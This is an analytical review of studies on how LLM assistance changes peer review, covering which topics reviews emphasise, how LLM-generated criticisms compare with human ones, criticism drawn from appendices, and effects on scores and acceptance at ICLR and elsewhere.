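NeurIPS is a useful comparison because it seems to have had no such box to remove. *A review form*, a personal copy of what appears to be the 2022 NeurIPS form, lists originality as one of four things to cover in the general box for strengths and weaknesses. If LLM help by itself made reviewers pay less attention to originality, the flagged NeurIPS reviews should show this too, but they barely do. Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, that nearly all the NeurIPS reviews are of accepted papers. They could have tested this by repeating the ICLR comparison on accepted papers alone, since ICLR 2025 has 3,703 of them.

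The change to ICLR's form does not fully explain the decline in mentions of originality. Mentions also declined after 2023 at NeurIPS, where ICLR's form could not have affected them, and Wu and colleagues do not list originality among the aspects that peaked at ICLR in 2023. They also do not say which text boxes they included. If they left out the one on novelty, its removal could not have directly lowered their figures.

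Other things changed at ICLR too. The collection grew from 4,915 papers for the 2023 edition to 10,497 for 2025, so ICLR needed many more reviewers. According to ICLR's reviewer guides, reviewers had 12 days to write their reports in 2023 and three weeks in 2024. The instructions are otherwise almost identical. In both years ICLR told reviewers to consider whether a submission presents novel findings, so it had not decided that originality mattered less.

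The decline in remarks on originality across all ICLR reviews after 2023 is similarly hard to attribute to LLMs. Only 15% of the 2024 and 2025 reviews were flagged as LLM-assisted. If those reviews would otherwise have contained a typical number of remarks on originality, removing all of those remarks would have lowered the average by 15%. A larger decline would require another cause, or many LLM-assisted reviews that the method missed.

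Wu and colleagues could have separated the effect of LLM assistance from that of the review form by comparing flagged and unflagged reviews from 2024 and 2025, when no reviewer had the novelty box. Those editions contain about 55,000 unflagged reviews. Wu and colleagues made this comparison for review length but not for aspects. Some of the unflagged reviews would be LLM-assisted, which would shrink any difference but not create one. Another check would be to delete the novelty box from the 2023 reviews and count the aspects again. Gusev deleted that box in his study of overlapping criticism, and deleted the questions box from 2024 reviews as a control.

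Reviewers kept discussing originality under the new form. *RubricReviewer* (2026), a paper on generating reviews with LLMs, sorts excerpts from ICLR 2024 and 2025 reviews under 40 criteria. Among the excerpts on ideas and methods, 27% concern whether the core contribution is new and clearly different from earlier work, the largest share for any criterion in that group. There is no matching figure for 2023, so this can't show whether discussion of originality declined.

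### Reviews of the same manuscript

Gartenberg and colleagues, the editors of *Organization Science*, avoided the problem of comparing different years. They had all 10,389 reviews that 2,519 reviewers had typed into the journal's system since January 2021 instead of uploading as PDFs. They counted the words on each of five topics and turned the counts into shares, so that long reviews would not score higher on every topic.

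They then related these shares to the Pangram detector's score, which runs from 0 for wholly human text to 1 for wholly AI-written text. Their model gives each manuscript and each reviewer a separate baseline (fixed effects), so it compares reviews of the same manuscript and accounts for reviewers who always write more about theory or data than others. Reviewers of one manuscript work from the same instructions at about the same time, so a new form or a change in the field is unlikely to explain the result.

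The table shows how much each topic's share changes as the score goes from 0 to 1, measured in standard deviations of that share before ChatGPT. The 95% intervals are based on the standard errors that Gartenberg and colleagues report.

| Topic | Examples of words counted | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | theoretical, mechanism, framework | +0.25 | 0.04 to 0.46 |
| Contribution | research gap, significance, implications | +0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
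| Clarity | readable, well-written, confusing | −0.02 | −0.22 to 0.19 |
| Data | sample, experiment, panel | −0.28 | −0.49 to −0.07 |
| Empirics | regression, estimate, endogenous | −0.10 | −0.31 to 0.11 |

AI-written reviews covered data less and theory more, though the evidence for this is moderate. Both results are significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which would be a fairer standard for testing five topics. They are also partly the same result, because the topic shares add up to one, so a larger share for theory means a smaller share for at least one other topic. And if LLMs use the words "framework" and "mechanism" more often than human reviewers do, the theory count will rise even when the reviewer's points are the same.

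Contribution is the closest of the five topics to originality, and it shows no sign of a decline. The interval makes a drop of more than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. But a word count doesn't distinguish assessment from polite praise. A reviewer could write "This paper makes a contribution of real significance," which adds two to the count, without comparing the paper with any other work.

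At this journal, the AI-written reviews were about 27 words longer than the human ones, on an average of roughly 1,120, and the margin of error is several times larger than that difference. Extra length therefore can't explain the change in shares.

Gartenberg and colleagues also found that AI-written reviews covered a narrower range. They reduced the five shares to two axes, running roughly from data to theory and from substance to presentation, and plotted each review as a point. Reviews scoring above 70% clustered more tightly than those scoring zero. Only 118 reviews seem to have scored above 70%, but the pattern held when the researchers compared them with an equally small random sample of human reviews.

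The conclusion that AI use "biases" reviews towards theory is stronger than the study's method allows. Fixed effects control for a reviewer's permanent habits but not for the circumstances of a particular review. A reviewer may turn to an LLM when short of time or unfamiliar with a manuscript's statistics, and would then have written less about the data even without the LLM.

Thiel's reply to the editors, *In defense of more and better AI* (2026), does not dispute their finding on theory and data. She objects to other parts of the analysis, including their measure of readability, which she thinks rewards Anglo-American taste in prose. She also points out that a manuscript in the middle band of AI scores, from 30% to 70%, may contain an argument that its author worked out alone and had an LLM write up. The same applies to reviews, where this band has grown fastest, so a reviewer may have chosen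 the topics even if an LLM wrote the text.

Thiel proposes that journals train their own AI system to help reviewers with literature and theory, which would give people more time to examine methods. The editors' results partly support this, since data is the topic that AI-written reviews neglected. However, judging originality depends on knowing the literature, so her proposal would also leave much of that judgement to the system.

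The *Organization Science* results do not show whether LLM-assisted reports contain more summary, because none of the five topics covers it. They are also evidence against the idea that LLM help draws reviewers into technical detail, at least in management research, where LLM-assisted reports discussed theory more and data less. Flagged reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 do mention originality less than unaided reviews from ICLR 2023, even though the word list should have favoured the opposite result. LLM help may be the reason, but the missing box or a different population of reviewers could also explain the difference, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

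## What do language models criticise, and do reviewers take it over?

When a reviewer and an LLM have both worked on a review, it is hard to tell which of them contributed each point. Researchers have therefore given papers to LLMs with no reviewer involved and sorted the resulting criticisms. This doesn't show whether reviewers adopt such criticisms when they see them, which is harder to study.

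### Validity before novelty

In *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025), Shin, Tang and colleagues compared the output of eight LLMs from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, with expert criticism of 676 papers that ICLR rejected from its 2021 to 2024 conferences. They left accepted papers out of the main comparison because OpenReview, which hosts ICLR's reviews, shows the revised versions of those papers, so the models would have read a different text from the one the reviewers saw.

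Shin and colleagues gave every strength and weakness two labels. One is for the target, such as the method, the experiments or prior research. The other is for the criterion, which can be validity (close to soundness), novelty, clarity, impact or nothing specific. If *n*ᵢ of a model's weaknesses concern criterion *i*, that criterion's share of the model's attention is

*f*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ

and the full set of shares is the model's "focus distribution". Strengths have a distribution of their own. An LLM assigned the labels, and on a sample it agreed well with two of the researchers (kappa of about 0.8).

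The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σᵢ *f*ᵢ log(*f*ᵢ / *g*ᵢ), measures how much a model's distribution *g* differs from the experts' distribution *f*, and is zero when the two are identical. Suppose 60% of the experts' complaints concern validity, 20% novelty and 20% clarity, while the model's shares are 80%, 5% and 15%. The three terms are −0.173, 0.277 and 0.058, which sum to a divergence of 0.162, and the largest term comes from the model's neglect of novelty. The eight models' actual scores, averaged over targets and criteria, lay between 0.081 and 0.151.

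Criticisms from both experts and models were mostly about validity, but a lack of novelty came up rarely in the models' criticisms and much more often in the experts'. Praise from experts focused more on novelty than on validity, while the opposite was true of praise from models. This pattern didn't depend on model size or on whether a model was trained to reason before answering.

Shin and colleagues also checked whether a model and the experts raised points with the same labels on the same paper. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the experts' labels and adds few others. The score was 0.77 for validity and 0.13 for complaints about novelty.

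For the experts' list, however, Shin and colleagues took the main points from the area chair's meta-review and filled in details from the individual reports, because they wanted the points that had decided whether the paper was accepted. An area chair explaining a rejection will keep "the idea is not new" and drop a request for one more experiment. The models' lists were not filtered this way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much an LLM differs from a single human reviewer.

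Training can also reduce these models' neglect of novelty. After Shin and colleagues trained GPT-4o on their data, it criticised novelty about as often as the experts did, and the divergence between its overall mix of criticisms and theirs fell to 0.022. But it matched the experts' criticisms of individual papers less well than any of the other nine systems tested, with an overall F1 score of 0.306.

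### Forty-five scientists check the criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the criticisms are good, which topic counts cannot show. Kim and Yoon's group is not the one that surveyed ICML's reviewers. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, one at a time. The criticisms were of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The papers cover the physical, biological and health sciences, so this evidence extends well beyond machine learning.

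The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites. It could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support each with quotations.

A scientist from the paper's subfield first decided whether each criticism was correct. The scientist then rated the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2 and, if it was at least marginally significant, decided whether the evidence for it was sufficient. The last column below shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

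| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more than the reviewer's. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer, while the other two models' leads could have been due to chance.

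The limit of five criticisms more likely helped the models than hurt them on this measure, although Kim, Yoon and colleagues regard it as a stricter bar. A reviewer limited to five points will keep the important ones. The human reviewers averaged almost nine, and every small request or comment about a typo lowers the share that passes. The rule about quotations must also have raised the models' scores for evidence. Significance is partly a matter of taste, since two scientists rating the same criticism chose the same level only 60% of the time.

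In their written comments, the scientists most often praised the models for statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments), such as noticing that a study had no proper validation data. Another 28 comments of praise concerned the authors' code. In a physics paper on neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the released program and found that a reader could not tell which of two formulations the authors had run. The scientist who assessed that criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long.

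The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that a model lacked knowledge of the field's norms. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The paper did lack that detail, but the experiment was at CERN, where collaborations keep such material internal and nobody expects an ordinary paper to include it. Demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope drew 46 comments. In another 37 cases, a model reported that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the authors had described their correction and given its equation.

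About a quarter of the models' criticisms (26%) did not appear in any human review of the same paper. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, but rated them highly significant slightly less often than criticisms that human reviewers had also raised. Models can therefore add usefully to a review, mostly by making checks that people skip for lack of time.

The study is less informative about originality. Its ratings cover criticisms on any topic, not just originality, and *Nature*-family editors had already judged every paper in it new enough to publish. But the models' main weakness is that they don't know what a subfield treats as normal practice, which suggests they would also struggle to recognise what it would regard as a new idea.

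### A different version, a different review

The models in these two studies are old, and newer ones criticise different things. For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review the same 24 submissions to ICLR 2027 in November 2026, before the conference made its decisions. Guo used ICLR's own form, on which reviewers give critical strengths and weaknesses and rate presentation, soundness and "informativeness". The form does not mention novelty by name.

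Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, raised novelty as a weakness in 18% of its reviews. For Opus 4.7, released ten weeks later, and the six later Claude models that Guo tested, the figure ranged from 46% to 83%. For the GPT and Gemini models, it ranged from 0% to 21%. The sample was small (18% is only four reviews), so the figure for any one model is rough. But all seven newer Claude models raised novelty as a weakness far more often than Opus 4.6, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

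Longer lists explain some of the increase. When Guo had the critiques of a larger set of papers rewritten in a uniform format, Opus 5.5's contained a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's contained 12. A review counts as raising novelty if it does so even once, so a longer list is more likely to count. If the share of points about novelty had stayed the same and the points were independent, a list 2.25 times as long would increase the figure from 18% to 1 − 0.82^2.25, or about 36%. That is still below the lowest figure for the newer Claude models.

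Memory may explain more of the difference in how often models raise novelty. Guo showed the models only the titles of 60 papers from ICLR 2026. Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of them and named 27 first authors, all correctly, while Opus 4.6 recognised one paper. Two GPT models recognised none, and two Gemini models recognised one and three respectively. In the main test, the models could not search the web and Guo had removed the reference lists, so a model could compare a submission only with work that it remembered or that the submission described. The models that recognised the most papers also raised novelty most often, but Guo does not test whether memory is the reason.

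Doubts about a paper's significance also fell, from 41% of reviews by Opus 4.6 to 21% by Opus 5.5, and from 42% by Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% by Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The Gemini 4 models reported mathematical or technical errors in 33% to 62% of their reviews, whereas Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 never did. GPT models wrote in at least half of their reviews that a paper's claims went beyond its evidence. A reviewer's choice of model therefore affects which faults they hear about. Shin and colleagues' finding on novelty describes earlier models, and it may still hold for GPT and Gemini but no longer fits Claude.

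The two model versions differed even more in their ratings than in their criticisms. ICLR 2027 reviewers rate papers from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. Opus 4.6 gave at least a 3 to 82% of the 24 papers and Opus 5.5 to 12%, while 31% of the human reviews gave at least a 3. Guo repeated the comparison in a preregistered test on 183 randomly chosen submissions and found 62% for Opus 4.6 and 10% for Opus 5.5, with no paper moving up. Telling both versions that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions did not close the gap. They mostly agreed about which papers were better, with a rank correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers, but differed greatly in how good a paper had to be to get a 3.

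Guo removed every score and recommendation from Opus 4.6's and Opus 5.5's reviews of 79 papers to find out how much of this change came from the criticisms themselves. A third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then rated the critiques without seeing the papers. It favoured acceptance 35 percentage points less often when it read Opus 5.5's critique instead of Opus 4.6's. After another model rewrote the critiques to remove words such as "serious" and "minor", 24 points of the difference remained, so harsher wording explained only part of it.

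GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's, so invented faults don't explain the newer version's longer lists. A longer list of mostly genuine faults makes the same paper look worse, at least to another model. Guo's experiment did not include human reviewers, who might react in the same way or might discount the length.

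### Raising novelty and judging it

We can't tell whether the newer Claude models have overcome the neglect of originality without knowing how often good reviewers raise it on the same papers, and Guo gives no human rate. A model that questions the novelty of 83% of submissions might be right about most of them, or it might have learned to write this because reviewers often do.

In the nearest comparison, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) collected human reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2026 and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review the same papers. Software then grouped all the weaknesses raised by humans and models into 14 themes by similarity of meaning. One of the most frequent themes overall combined limited methodological novelty with poor justification of the design. Models and humans differed most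 clearly on other themes, with models complaining more about missing comparisons with other methods and humans complaining more about computing costs.

This evidence suggests that both humans and LLMs raise technical details. But the themes are too coarse to show who questioned originality more, because the theme that covers originality also includes complaints about design. The comparison also treats the ICLR 2026 reviews as human, though LLMs wrote part of them.

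To judge novelty well, a reviewer has to identify the closest earlier work and explain what the new paper adds to it. *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?* (Information Matters, 2026), written by the developers of a benchmark for this task, reports that LLMs write clear assessments and identify a paper's main contributions reasonably well, but struggle with finer distinctions. When a paper makes several contributions, the models tend to discuss only some of them. General-purpose models were also too positive. That doesn't describe Opus 5.5 well, which is another reason to ask which version a study tested.

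Suppose an LLM writes that the imaginary flood-forecasting paper "offers limited novelty, since it combines known components". The same criticism would fit thousands of papers. An area chair can use it only if it names the earlier flood model that already combined those components. Guo's count does not distinguish criticisms that name the earlier work from those that don't.

Guo's models were inconsistent in how much weight they gave a criticism. All four of the main models identified the same mismatch between the abstract and a later section of a paper that had won an award at ICML 2026, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2. GPT-6.1 Sol did not recognise 20 of the award-winning papers, and it rated 16 of those below the acceptance line. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez similarly found that human reviewers rated the papers ICLR chose for talks above those it accepted only as posters,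 but that none of the three models did so more than chance would explain. Awards and talks are imperfect signs of quality, and reviewers' scores help to determine which papers get them. Even so, the models seem better at finding faults than at deciding whether a paper's importance outweighs them.

### Criticism from the appendix

Conference papers have a page limit but their appendices usually don't, so authors put further proofs, settings and results there. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, measured how much of a model's criticism comes from the appendix. They took up the question because most of the main concerns in reviews of their own recent submissions came from deep in the appendix.

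Ghosh and colleagues took 200 papers from each of four conferences: ICLR 2027 and the 2026 editions of ACL, EMNLP and COLM, which cover language processing and language models. All the papers had appendices of at least 15 pages. They gave each paper to two GPT and two Claude models with a prompt like one a hurried reviewer might write, two sentences asking for a review in the conference's style. They then gave each review and its paper back to the model that had written the review and asked which section each weakness came from, allowing up to two sections per weakness. They counted a weakness as appendix-related if any of its evidence came from the appendix.

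By that definition, about half or more of the weaknesses were appendix-related for almost every model and conference. The share stayed below 30% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, so the pattern is new. It also did not depend on how the model received the paper, since GPT-6 Astra exceeded 50% through the chat website, a coding tool and two kinds of direct access.

Ghosh and colleagues built a human baseline from one review of each of 800 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2024 that had appendices of at least ten pages. They used GPT-6.1 Sol to locate the weaknesses.

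| ICLR reviews | Appendix-related weaknesses | From the appendix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 2021 to 2024 editions | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Four LLMs, 2027 edition | 62.0% | 14.2% |

Ghosh and colleagues' own figures seem to contradict their interpretation of this, that models give every line of a paper equal weight. If criticism were spread evenly over about ten pages of main text and at least fifteen of appendix, at least 60% of it would come from the appendix alone, but only 14% does. Another 48% of all weaknesses, most of the remaining appendix-related criticism, combine the appendix with the main text. In one of their examples, a model detected that an equation in the main text weights a term by a variable, while two appendix sections report a fixed weight of 1.0.

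This is consistency checking, which the scientists in the *Nature*-family study also noticed as a strength. Consistency matters for soundness and replicability, and authors should want to know about such mismatches before publication. Ghosh and colleagues accept that many of the points are valid but did not measure how many.

Their stronger evidence of a narrow focus is that the models almost never criticised a paper's opening pages, where authors explain the problem and why it matters, whereas human reviewers often did. Guo's finding that doubts about significance fell in two product lines also suggests a narrow focus. If the flood paper addressed a problem that no water agency has, a current LLM might well check every table without pointing this out.

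Human and model criticisms of the appendix differ less than the abstract suggests. Ghosh and colleagues write in the abstract that human criticism of the appendix mainly concerns presentation and the paper's core idea. In their count, presentation accounts for 32% of the human points and 2% of the models', but the core idea accounts for only 1.7% and 1.4%. Many of the human complaints about presentation were that essential material had been moved to the appendix.

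A large share of appendix criticism also doesn't prove that it displaces other criticism. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses in papers whose appendices Guo had removed, so it had plenty of objections to the main text. Restoring the appendix and references changed only one of 68 ratings by three models. That result is weaker than it looks, because two of the models gave nearly every paper a 2 whatever they read, but it gives no sign that appendix criticism drives a model's rating. A human reviewer with only one evening, however, has less time to consider the paper's idea after checking a point about Appendix G.

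### Does it reach the posted reviews?

Ghosh and colleagues then looked for the same habit in the reviews that people had submitted to ICLR, using 200 reviews from each edition.

| Reviews written in | Share of weaknesses that involve the appendix |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5% |
| 2021 | 8.4% |
| 2022 | 8.4% |
| 2023 | 6.4% |
| 2024 | 6.1% |
| 2025 | 11.3% |
| 2026 | 27.6% |

Ghosh and colleagues describe the 2025 figure as a sharp rise, but it is barely above the figure for 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The evidence for a change depends on the data from 2026, when reviewers could use GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ghosh and colleagues infer that the reviewers' tools, rather than the reviewers themselves, had begun to read appendices more closely. They are more careful in their list of limitations, where they call this a correlation in time.

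The sample could account for part of the rise. It contains only papers with long appendices, so 27.6% is too high for ICLR papers in general. The minimum appendix length also rose, from ten pages for the 2021 to 2024 editions to fifteen for 2027, and a longer appendix gives any reviewer more to criticise. But if criticism grew in proportion to length, appendices would have to be about four and a half times as long as those covered by the reviews from 2024 to explain the whole increase. ICLR also changed its form for 2027 to make reviewers list "critical" weaknesses, which should, if anything, have discouraged remarks about details in an appendix.

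Errors by GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that located the weaknesses, are a less likely cause, because the same model was used on the human reviews of every year. Ghosh and colleagues checked a sample by hand but give no error rate. One kind of bias could still grow over time, because a complaint that mentions "Appendix B.3" is easier to locate than one that only calls the settings arbitrary. If reviewers asked an LLM to make their points more specific, the measured share could rise even though the points were still their own.

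Ghosh and colleagues chose not to ask whether an LLM had helped with any particular review, but the size of the effect can still be compared with other estimates of LLM use. Suppose that 62% of the weaknesses supplied by models are appendix-related, and that 8.4% of those from reviewers are, as before. If *x* is the share of weaknesses supplied by models, then 0.62*x* + 0.084(1 − *x*) = 0.276, which gives an *x* of about 36%. This is close to MELD's estimate that an LLM drafted or expanded at least 38% of ICLR 2027 reviews. The close match is partly luck, because *x* is a share of weaknesses rather than reviews, and reviewers used many models besides the four that Ghosh and colleagues tested. But the comparison does show that known levels of LLM use are high enough to produce the increase.

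This makes the appendix figures better evidence than the fall in originality mentions that reviewers take over a model's criticisms. A change of form could largely explain that fall. An LLM that only corrects a reviewer's English is unlikely to add objections about page 25. The most likely explanation for the appendix figures is that many reviewers submitted criticisms they took from a model.

It is less clear whether LLMs changed how anyone judged a paper. If the whole increase comes from reports that an LLM wrote and the reviewer barely read, reviewers who do their own thinking may be no more interested in appendices than before. Comparing flagged with unflagged reviews from 2026 would help. A rise among unflagged reviews would suggest that LLMs influence even reviewers who write their own reports, although some unflagged reviews would be LLM text that the detector missed.

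### Seeing the model's list first

A reviewer can take over a model's criticisms through anchoring or over-reliance, which have different effects. Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay close to whatever information came first. Over-reliance means accepting a model's output without checking it enough.

Suppose an LLM lists eight weaknesses in the flood paper's experiments but does not comment on its idea. One reviewer sees the list before reading the paper, checks every point, deletes two that are wrong, and never asks whether the idea is new. This reviewer is anchored by the list without over-relying on it, and writes an accurate but narrow report. Another reviewer reads the paper first, notes that an older model does the same thing, and then pastes in all eight weaknesses unchecked, so the report covers originality but includes two false criticisms. In a study of posted reviews,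 the second reviewer would probably appear more dependent on the LLM, although only the first based the choice of what to evaluate on its output.

Distinguishing overreliance from anchoring requires an experiment that controls when reviewers see a model's list of criticisms. Researchers could show the list to some reviewers before they read the paper, to others after they had written down their own view, and never to a third group. If the list contained a planted error and omitted a serious flaw, reviewers who repeated the error would be relying on the list too much. If those who saw the list first missed the flaw more often than those who saw it last, that would indicate anchoring. Conference records can't replace this experiment because they don't include when a reviewer consulted a model.

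In the *Nature*-family study, between 82% and 86% of the models' criticisms were correct. If errors were independent, a reviewer who copied five criticisms without checking them would repeat at least one wrong one 52% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 63% of the time with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Some of these errors take work to find, since a reviewer can refute the claim that something is missing only by searching the paper and its supplements. Others take experience to recognise. A particle physicist knows that CERN keeps its fit parameters internal, but a reviewer from a neighbouring field, who has more reason to ask an LLM for help, may well repeat its complaint that the parameters are missing.

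## Do scores and acceptance decisions change?

What reviews discuss can change without changing the scores, and Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two in flagged reviews. In two observational studies, reviewers whose text a detector flagged scored papers slightly higher than other reviewers. A randomised trial at ICML 2026 found no effect on scores, but the organisers randomised the rule on LLM use, not the use itself, and many reviewers ignored the rule.

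### Scores for the same paper

Good papers get higher scores whoever reviews them, so a fair comparison needs several reviews of the same paper. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) made this comparison using all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. They flagged a review if GPTZero, a commercial detector, put the probability of purely human writing below 50%. This rule also flagged 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT, so they subtracted that error rate and estimate that at least 15.8% of the ICLR 2024 reviews had LLM help. About half of the submissions received at least one flagged review.

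The score comparison used the 3,357 submissions with at least one flagged and two unflagged reviews. One unflagged review served as a rough guide to the paper's quality, and the flagged score was compared with the other unflagged score. Every possible combination was included, with results weighted so that each paper counted equally. Flagged reviews scored 0.14 points higher on average (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19). ICLR allowed scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so the same average would result if one flagged reviewer in fourteen had given a 5 instead of a 3. The gap was widest, at 0.45 points, where the review used as a guide had given the paper a 1.

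The steps on this scale are unequal, so Russo Latona and colleagues also fitted a model that uses only the order of the scores:

log[Pr(score ≤ *a*) / Pr(score > *a*)] = α*ₐ* − γ*L*

*L* is 1 for a flagged review and 0 otherwise, and the odds of a score above any given *a* are *e*^γ times as high for a flagged review as for an unflagged one. By the study's estimate, when a flagged and an unflagged review of the same paper give different scores, the flagged review's score is higher 53.4% of the time. The 14.4% in the abstract expresses the same finding, because 53.4% is about 14% larger than 46.6%, the share of these pairs in which the flagged review's score is lower.

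This method holds the paper constant but not the reviewer. Reviewers who are short of time or new to a topic may be more likely to use an LLM, and might also have given higher scores without one. The detector may also introduce error. The words that best predict a GPTZero flag include "commendable", "meticulous" and "excels", which reviewers mostly use for praise. If GPTZero flags praise more readily than criticism, flagged reviews will have higher scores even where no LLM was involved. Researchers could check this by testing whether the old reviews that GPTZero flags by mistake also score above other reviews of the same papers.

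### Acceptance at ICLR 2024

To study decisions, Russo Latona and colleagues paired papers that had exactly one flagged review with papers that had the same number of reviews, none of them flagged. All but one of the second paper's scores had to match the first paper's unflagged scores. For example, a paper with unflagged scores of 5 and 6 and a flagged 8 could be paired with one that scored 5, 6 and 7. Among the candidates, they chose the paper whose abstract and reviews were closest in meaning to those of the first.

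People cite their results as several different percentages, which the table lists together. "Borderline" papers are those whose matching scores average at least 5 but less than 6.

| Papers | Acceptance rate without a flagged review | Difference with one | Relative change in the rate | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched papers | 37.0% | +3.1 points | about +8% | +13.8% |
| Borderline papers | 73.6% | +4.9 points | +6.5% | +31.1% |

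The odds are the number of accepted papers for each rejected one. They are 2.8 to 1 at an acceptance rate of 73.6% and about 3.65 to 1 at 78.5%, an increase of 31%. ICLR accepted about five more papers in every hundred, so reading the 31% as a rise in the acceptance rate overstates the effect almost fivefold. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, repeats the main figures and adds open-source detectors.

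The acceptance result is weaker than the score result. The matched papers can differ in ways that affect both who reviews them and whether they are accepted, and only about a fifth of the pairs shared a keyword. Russo Latona and colleagues tested how large a hidden difference would have to be to undo the borderline finding. Without one, each paper in a pair has a 50% chance of being the one with the flagged review. The finding loses statistical significance once a hidden difference can shift those chances beyond about 52% and 48%.

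They also tested seven score bands, and the estimate was statistically significant only in the borderline one. It was nearly as large, at 4.3 points, for papers whose matching scores averaged between 3 and 4, although one generous review should rarely get such a paper accepted. According to the appendix, ICLR apparently accepted 21% of papers with no flagged review whose matching scores averaged below 2. That is surprisingly high, since a score of 1 means "strong reject" and ICLR accepted 30.5% of submissions overall, so there may be an error in the data or in how they sorted it.

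The higher scores alone would predict a smaller rise in acceptance than the reported 4.9 percentage points. In Sharma and colleagues' model of ICLR decisions, each extra point of mean score multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 28. A rise of 0.14 in one of four reviews lifts the mean by 0.035, which multiplies the odds by 28^0.035, or 1.12. For a paper with a 73.6% chance of acceptance, that adds about two percentage points. The reported figure has a margin of error of more than four points either way, so two points is well within that range and is the safer estimate.

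### LLM-assisted reviews of LLM-assisted papers

Authors use LLMs too, which raises the possibility that LLM-assisted reviewers favour LLM-assisted papers. Sharma and colleagues looked for such a preference by applying their 15% cut-off for LLM text to papers as well as reviews. Their estimates rest on word frequencies from computer science abstracts, which makes them rougher still for reviews. The flags sort the reviews into four groups, with these average scores:

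| Paper | Review | ICLR 2024 and 2025, overall (1 to 10) | NeurIPS 2025, overall (1 to 6) | NeurIPS 2025, originality (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 5.12 | 4.31 | 2.78 |
| Human | LLM-assisted | 5.37 | 4.29 | 2.84 |
| LLM-assisted | Human | 4.15 | 4.20 | 2.63 |
| LLM-assisted | LLM-assisted | 4.78 | 4.34 | 2.81 |

At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviewers scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. To allow for differences between research areas, Sharma and colleagues fitted the model

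score = β₀ + β₁*P* + β₂*R* + β₃*PR* + area effects

where *P* is 1 for an LLM-assisted paper and *R* is 1 for an LLM-assisted review. The coefficient β₃ measures the extra generosity when both are 1. It came out at 0.38 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.53), which looks like favouritism.

Comparing reviews of the same paper removes most of this difference. Among the 10,945 papers with both LLM-assisted and unassisted reviews, LLM-assisted reviewers scored human-written papers 0.24 points higher than unassisted reviewers did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.34 points higher. The 0.10-point gap between these two figures could be due to chance (*p* = 0.058).

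Sharma and colleagues attribute the apparent favouritism toward LLM-assisted papers to how LLM-assisted reviews score weak papers. They used one unflagged review to grade each paper and compared the remaining reviews. On papers graded 3 or lower, LLM-assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points above the others, but on strong papers there was no gap. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the papers graded 3 or lower and 2.2% of those graded 8 or higher. Together, these patterns could look like favouritism even if no reviewer cared how a paper was written. For example, if LLM-assisted reviewers added half a point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, and 80% of LLM-assisted papers but only 40% of human-written ones were weak, LLM-assisted papers would gain 0.4 points on average and human-written papers 0.2.

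This explanation probably accounts for most of the effect but not all of it, because leniency of half a point cannot produce a gain of 0.63. The rest probably arises because the four groups contain different papers, a problem that the within-paper comparison avoids. Sharma and colleagues repeated that comparison for each quality grade and found no significant favouritism in any. But each grade contained only 29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers, too few to rule out a moderate preference, and the regression still showed one among papers of middling quality.

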